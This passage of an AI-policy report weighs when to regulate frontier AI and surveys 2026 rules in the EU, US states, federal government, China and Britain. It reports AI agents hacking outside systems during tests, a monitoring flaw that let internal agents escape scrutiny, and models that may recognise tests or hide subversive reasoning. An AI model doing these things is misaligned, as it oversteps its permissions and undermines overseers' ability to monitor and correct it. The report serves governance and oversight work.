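The break-even probability is lower if lawmakers can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the cost c is spread evenly over ten years, and after two years it is clear which scenario has arrived. If it is the gradual scenario and the legislature then repeals the rule, the rule will have cost only 0.2c. With e at 0.3 and L at 10c, the break-even probability falls from 33% to about 9%.

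That result depends on repeal happening. If repeal has only an even chance of happening, the break-even probability is about 23%. An expiry date makes repeal more likely, because the rule ends unless lawmakers vote to keep it. But in the rapid scenario, a divided legislature might let a useful rule expire.

A low-cost requirement can be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm directly. Suppose a reporting requirement costs 0.1c and the evidence it produces raises the effectiveness of a later rule from 0.3 to 0.4. In the rapid scenario, that improvement is worth c, so the requirement's expected benefit exceeds its cost if p is above 10%. This calculation puts Casper and colleagues' argument in numerical form. The argument fails if nobody uses the reports.

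### Adopting a technology while learning its harms

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use a fuller model to study a related problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

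A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if it can't switch back

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology. The loss includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

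Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By the paper's formula, μ falls to about 13% after ten quiet years and 8% after twenty. The best policy is therefore to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

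If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When the possible damage is large, faster growth calls for slower adoption, partly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the more distant future worth more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption.

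The 60-year figure depends heavily on the example's assumption that the discount rate, 4% a year, is barely above the 3.8% growth rate. At those rates, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is worth $500 today, compared with about $71 at the lower growth rate. The direction of the result is more useful than the number of years, and Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt whose conclusions need caution.

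The model also includes the market failure that Cochrane asked for. Companies bear only part of the damage a disaster would cause, so they adopt the technology too early. A tax on its use can correct this if regulators know the likely damage in each sector. If regulators know less, they can still improve the outcome by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

The engineer and the two economists all start from uncertainty and the value of learning, but the engineer wants most rules to wait for evidence of harm, while in the economists' model the riskiest uses of the technology wait for evidence of safety. Much of the difference comes from irreversibility, which the model assumes and the engineer attributes mainly to regulation.

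The model has two important gaps when applied to frontier AI. It assumes society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, slow adoption also slows learning. The model also links damage to adoption, but internal tests and lone attackers can do harm even if no sector adopts the technology.

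### Where the simple sum misleads

The break-even calculation compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also act later. If it can wait until it knows which scenario it is in, and then adopt the rule at the same cost c only if it is needed, waiting saves the whole cost in the gradual scenario. If delay means the rule averts 20% of the loss instead of 30%, acting now is better only when p exceeds 50%, up from 33%. If research during the wait makes the later rule at least as effective as the early one, waiting is better whenever p is below 100%.

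This is the best argument for waiting, but it depends on the later rule arriving in time. A legislature that needs three years to act after the danger becomes clear may prevent very little harm. The argument is also weaker if the early rule can be reversed. If lawmakers can repeal it after two years, as in the previous example, acting now is better than waiting once p is above about 17%.

The sum also treats p, e and L as known, although nobody has measured them for AI. The result is most sensitive to L, which is also the value on which estimates differ most. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people will find almost any rule worthwhile, while someone who expects only ordinary accidents will find very few that are. Harm can also occur in the gradual scenario, which is a reason to act. But a rule that delays useful models may do more harm in the rapid scenario, when each month of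 delay holds back larger benefits.

Finally, e differs greatly between dangers, which a single value hides. Methods for testing a model's hacking skills already work, so lawmakers have less to gain by postponing a duty to run those tests before release. A pass mark for loss of control would rely on tests that a model may detect, and better research could greatly improve it. For that danger, lawmakers can start by requiring developers to report incidents and give outside researchers access to models, which would help to produce the missing tests.

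## What can a binding standard require while the science is immature?

A developer can report that its agents broke into another company's servers even if nobody yet understands why they did it. But nobody can yet show that a frontier model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The table lists duties between these extremes that lawmakers can choose from, starting with those that need the least new science.

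| Requirement | What the developer must do | What an inspector can check | How a developer could meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish its safety framework and report serious incidents by a deadline | Whether the reports match internal logs and outsiders' complaints | Monitor so little that few incidents come to light |
| Documented process | Record the risks it considered, its decisions and who made them | Whether the records predate the decisions, and whether staff followed them | Write records that justify a decision it has already made |
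| Security | Restrict access to model weights and internal systems | Whether a hired attacker or a test agent can get past the controls | List controls that don't work on the live systems |
| Independent audit | Open its records and systems to outsiders and answer their findings | The auditor's evidence, independence and unresolved findings | Choose a narrow scope or a friendly auditor |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that a stated use is acceptably safe | Whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether the claims cover the danger | Write a long document that assumes its weakest point |
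| Numerical risk limit | Show that the probability of a stated harm is below a set figure | The data and assumptions behind the estimate | Adjust the assumptions until the figure fits |

### Reports, records and security

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during the company's own cybersecurity tests. It adds that incidents in Anthropic's testing initially went undetected. A developer with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report and could look safer than a careful competitor. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor. An inspector could test the monitoring by staging a harmless incident and seeing whether the company reports it.

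Good records can also hide bad decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because people overlooked uncomfortable knowledge. Aviation's software rules partly address this problem by requiring documentation that others can trace through the software's whole life. An AI standard could similarly require developers to link each danger they identify to a safeguard, and each safeguard to a test. An inspector could then spot an untested safeguard, but not a danger the developer had left off the list.

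Security relies on established methods, but an inspector has to try them on live systems. In March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic monitored its internal agents. It found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, and the monitor was then much less likely to check that activity. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed this flaw. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought it would be very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

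Standards cannot yet set numerical limits for most AI dangers, but a design rule can provide some of the same protection. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of a safety goal from conventional risk management: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI standard could require that no single failure let an agent reach the internet during a dangerous test. An inspector could switch off one barrier at a time and check that the others still keep the agent offline, without anyone having to estimate a probability. The rule would address a known fault, since misconfigured test environments gave both Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the internet in 2026.

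### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. Suppose a company wants its new model to write code for its own training systems. Its case could run as follows:

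1. Training did not reward subversion. The company provides its training tasks and shows that hiding things from the grader did not raise the score.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards subversion. The company provides the results, along with evidence that the model did not recognise the tests.
3. The model has never attempted subversion in internal use. The company provides its logs.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning. The company provides trials in which it planted such reasoning and counted how often the monitors caught it.

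The third claim depends on the fourth. If the logs show no attempts in 10,000 tasks and the monitors catch every attempt, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3 in 10,000. If the monitors catch only half of attempts, that upper limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000. If the company can't show that the monitors catch any, clean logs aren't evidence that attempts are rare. The fourth claim is also getting harder to support as models' written reasoning becomes less revealing.

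If the company can't support the fourth claim, the standard bars it from giving the model the job. The company loses time while researchers develop a better monitor, but the public is not exposed to the risk. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, the same gap in the science would let the company go ahead. Putting the burden of proof on the company also gives it a commercial reason to pay for the missing research.

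*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) bases a similar proposal on the precautionary principle. Under this principle, people who propose a possibly disastrous action must show that it is safe if scientists don't agree that it is. But someone still has to look for missing claims. Apollo's four claims, for example, would not show whether criminals could misuse the model.

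### Whether this amounts to a ban

Critics can object that no developer can prove a frontier model safe, so requiring proof would ban frontier AI even though no legislature had voted to do so. Besides burdening developers, the requirement would make patients and other users wait longer for useful products.

A safety case has to show that the risk from one stated use is acceptable, and that risk need not be zero. A company that can't show that its model is trustworthy may be able to show that the model can do little harm in a closed environment. It could start there, collect evidence and then apply for a wider use. Kasirzadeh recommends this kind of staged release for the most capable systems. Regulators could also accept weaker evidence for a model that summarises public documents than for one that runs a company's servers.

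This reply is much less convincing for models with public weights, because the developer can't limit how people use them after release. For the most capable of these models, a strict requirement might amount to a ban until the science improves. Lawmakers who want a ban should vote on it openly, and those who don't should specify in the law what evidence would be enough.

### How an if-then rule works

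An if-then rule on cyberattacks could have four parts:

1. **Capability threshold.** The rule names a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
2. **Test.** It states who tests for the capability, how and when.
3. **Required safeguard.** It lists the protections that a model above the threshold needs, such as vetting users and guarding the weights against theft.
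4. **Consequence.** If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must stop training or withhold the model until they are.

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, followed this pattern. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those American laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and called for new tests whenever training compute had grown fourfold. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed in the journal Science that governments adopt rules of this kind. Requirements would tighten automatically if AI reached certain milestones quickly and relax if progress slowed, so legislators would not have to predict whether progress would be rapid or gradual.

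In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on, and that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

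Anthropic's argument about competitors supports a binding rule, since a law could stop all the developers it covers at the same threshold. But writing an unclear test into law wouldn't make the test clear.

Other promises in company frameworks are too vague to enforce. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use external evaluations "as appropriate", and that OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". If a law only required companies to follow their own frameworks, an auditor could rarely find that a company had broken such a promise.

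### Thresholds that pass unnoticed

An if-then rule does nothing if the test misses the capability. Suppose five developers each have a model above the threshold, and each developer's test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one dangerous model goes undetected.

Kasirzadeh identified several ways this could happen under Anthropic's first framework. Red-teaming depends on the skill and imagination of the testers, who may miss an attack that a criminal would find. Better tools and more computing time can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. The framework considered models one at a time, although several models below the threshold might exceed it together. The joint attack on Hugging Face later showed that this concern was realistic.

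The thresholds can be arbitrary. The framework defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for these figures. A developer that wanted to avoid strict safeguards could argue for higher thresholds.

Drafters can make such failures less likely by setting the threshold at a weaker capability that usually appears before the dangerous one. They can also require safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold, so that safeguards apply when a test is inconclusive. Some harmless models would then carry unnecessary safeguards. Kasirzadeh also suggests tying developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models, which would discourage them from choosing weak tests.

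### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually worked with a nearly finished model through an online interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the AI company, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. They can check whether a monitor covers every agent even though nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned.

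In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Banking also has rules that protect both banks and their supervisors. Charnock and colleagues describe European Central Bank inspections, in which inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the inspected bank's systems but not change them. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

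Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators have so far needed companies' agreement to enter. Banking also shows that access is not enough to prevent failures. After three large American banks failed in 2023, members of Congress, bank trade associations and the banking agencies themselves put much of the blame on supervision.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised such evaluators "employee-like access" too. On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

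The table shows the main arrangements since then. It draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

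| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments with employee-like access, which METR publishes |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, investigating whether models attempt subversion |
| OpenAI | METR | A search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
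| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers want to hide. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

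The terms of publication matter as much as access. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR used a comparable right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers then know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it.

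A binding standard would also have to specify which ties to AI companies disqualify an evaluator, and this is still unsettled. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and it and Anthropic both expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Neither case shows that an evaluator is biased.

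Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if other measures failed, to a government body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the company to answer each serious finding before it proceeds.

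Voluntary arrangements also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, since evaluators may uncover problems that a company without evaluators can keep private. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, includes embedded evaluators in its proposals for legislation. A legal duty to host evaluators would remove the disadvantage among the companies it covers. But few organisations are qualified, and METR already serves both Anthropic and OpenAI, so lawmakers may have to phase in the duty.

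### Keeping a standard current

A legislature can put lasting duties in a statute and leave technical details to guidance. For example, the statute could require developers to monitor the agents they use internally, while the guidance lists the behaviour that monitors must currently catch. The statute should name the body that may change the guidance and require that body to publish its reasons. Otherwise officials could quietly weaken a duty by revising the details.

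Fixed review dates force that body to review the guidance even when nobody has complained. Frequent revision is feasible, as NIH showed with its later DNA guidelines. But a fixed date can be too late for a test that models suddenly master, such as AISI's hardest simulated network. The guidance could also require a review within, say, 60 days of any model passing a test in more than half of its attempts.

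Expiry clauses suit technical details better than basic duties. If a required test expires before experts agree on a replacement, developers should still have to show by other means that the risk is acceptable. They would then have a reason to help finish the replacement. If the duty also expired, a company that opposed the rule would gain by delaying the replacement.

### Standards written by the companies they bind

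Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a commercial race his own company is winning. A company that writes its own standard can choose thresholds its models will not reach, tests they will pass and vague wording such as "as appropriate".

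Regulators can't easily exclude AI developers from writing a standard, because developers know the most about their own systems. A rule written without them might require safeguards that don't work. But technical knowledge doesn't entitle developers to decide how much risk the public should accept. They could propose tests and supply evidence, while a public body sets the thresholds, approves the evaluators and publishes its reasons for accepting or rejecting the developers' proposals.

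Courts can also correct an industry's low standards. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932, in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly sailed without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be negligent even if it did what its competitors did. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's guidance on AI risk, can already carry legal weight because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. But a negligence case normally reaches court only after someone has suffered harm.

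### Standards backed by insurers

Insurers lose money when a customer causes an accident, so they have a reason to want standards that prevent one. They usually set premiums from records of past losses, but Trout and colleagues expect those records to lag behind AI. They propose that insurers also use the results of safety tests, much as cyber insurers can learn from simulated attacks on a customer's network. Companies with better results could then pay lower premiums. Governments could also recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or their own purchasing rules.

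Insurers have not yet shown that they can judge AI risks well. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers would also depend on the same immature tests as regulators, so a model that behaved well only during a test could earn its developer a discount.

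Trout and colleagues think coverage worth billions of dollars per customer is achievable by 2030, but even that would be small compared with the losses from the largest disasters. A $5 billion payout would cover only 5% of $100 billion in direct damage, and they estimate that a disaster of that size could cost the economy several trillion dollars in the worst case. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one fault could also lead to claims from many customers at once.

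Nuclear power provides a precedent for combining insurance with a public standard. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' liability to the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers could earn a similar limit if a federal body certified their safety practices. That would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also leave victims or the government to bear part of a catastrophe's cost. If certification relied on weak tests, a developer could receive the legal protection without making its models safer.

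## What timing have lawmakers chosen?

By early December 2026, the European Union, California and China had binding rules in force for companies that develop or offer general-purpose AI, and New York and Illinois were weeks away from joining them. The US federal government and Britain still relied on voluntary arrangements. Lawmakers in Europe and the American states acted before researchers had agreed on how to measure catastrophic risks. They required companies to disclose how they manage those risks but mostly let each company decide how much risk to accept. China set numerical pass marks, but for a different kind of risk.

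### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

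The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of that detail. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company also agrees to give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category closest to the attack on Hugging Face. But the company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

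Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be almost $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the rate Anthropic had reached in August.

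The Commission has started by asking companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. The companies can answer the questions about incidents from their own records, but the question about monitoring is harder because researchers are still working out how much oversight they are losing.

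The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. It also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urge EU leaders to go beyond information requests if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, because without that ability the Commission can't easily punish companies for misleading reports, only for missing ones.

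From December 2, 2027, the Act will require some organisations to assess how high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. This duty was postponed, but the Commission is already consulting on a template for the assessment. Comments close in January, more than ten months before the duty starts.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

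California's SB 53 applies to models that the public can't yet use. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the state can't block a model, and the law lets developers choose their own tests and risk thresholds.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviewed the law's design and implementation a year after it passed. The report describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. During that year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so some risks that lawmakers had treated as hypothetical are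 now documented.

California's system for checking AI companies is less developed than its disclosure rules. Singer and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. State officials also have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and which incident reports to examine first. The law had been in force for just over ten months when the report came out, which is very little time to show that it has prevented any harm.

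The report's contributors know the law well, but some have ties to the people it affects. Singer helped write the 2025 state report that proposed this approach. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

The text of SB 53 illustrates the concern about incidents. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking, not of deception, but lawyers could argue about whether their behaviour met the other conditions. The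 law might therefore not require developers to report an incident that researchers badly need to understand.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). At its August rate of revenue, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. The fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company of that size, although a public finding that it broke the law could drive customers away.

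Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties, but it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If time horizons double every seven months, models will by then handle tasks about six times as long as they could at signing, or about 23 times as long if horizons double every four months.

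Illinois has some reason to wait, given the shortage of qualified evaluators. But the delay is useful only if people use the time to train auditors and agree on methods. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws therefore share the weakness of any law that holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves.

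### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things:

- A classified process for testing models' hacking skills, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model".
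- A voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order imposes no safety duty on AI developers. The "Binding Operational Directives" it calls for bind federal agencies, which have to improve their own cyber defences. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release, though Congress could still create such a requirement.

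The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is probably long enough to test hacking skills, since one of OpenAI's models beat AISI's hardest network in about five hours. It is too short for some other investigations, such as Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models attempt subversion, which is due to last four months. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer a single day and still comply with the framework.

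The voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
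2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The outside audit would come well before Illinois's first one if the companies act promptly, but no regulator can penalise a company that doesn't. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On the same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety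 staff could help with that problem if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that existing laws remain unchanged. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Congress could later use such a definition to decide which companies a safety law covers.

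### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three proposals show how much lawmakers disagreed about timing.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Reasoning models have existed for less than three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

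On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of the bill resembles the state laws, but it would apply nationwide and prevent what its sponsors call a patchwork of state rules.

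Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care need not specify a test, because a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. The power to block models needs a clearer standard of proof, because developers have to know what would get a model approved.

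None of these proposals had become law by early December. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Trump's opposition to regulation also made agreement difficult, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

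Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favour lighter rules than some new members want. If he is right, the most likely federal law before the next president takes office in 2029 is one requiring disclosure, and state laws will remain important unless Congress overrides them.

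### China

China's government regulated chatbots early. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an incident during internal testing.

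*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the kind of pass mark that Western laws avoid. A service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. At least 90% of a sample of its other answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks the document covers concern content, including political content the government forbids, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

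China also has a binding technical standard for labelling AI-generated content. The authorities published a draft in September 2024, and the standard took effect on September 1, 2025. That was much faster than the first European standard under the AI Act, but specifying a label doesn't require inventing a new test, and Chinese regulators don't need the agreement of dozens of national institutes.

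The Chinese rules show that a government can set exact pass marks soon after a technology appears if it decides for itself what counts as a bad answer. They are therefore a poor precedent for standards on loss of control, where the difficulty is finding out what a model would do. They also illustrate John Cochrane's worry about censorship.

### Britain and the international declarations

British law does not require developers to submit their models to AISI for testing. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

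Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that conflict with those of larger markets. But the government could instead write basic duties now and adjust them later, because an incident report that meets New York's requirements is unlikely to conflict with anything the G20 agrees on.

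On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He can't impose one, so the date is a request to governments.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Shared alerts could still be useful, since an attack by AI agents can cross a border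 within seconds.

### How the regimes compare

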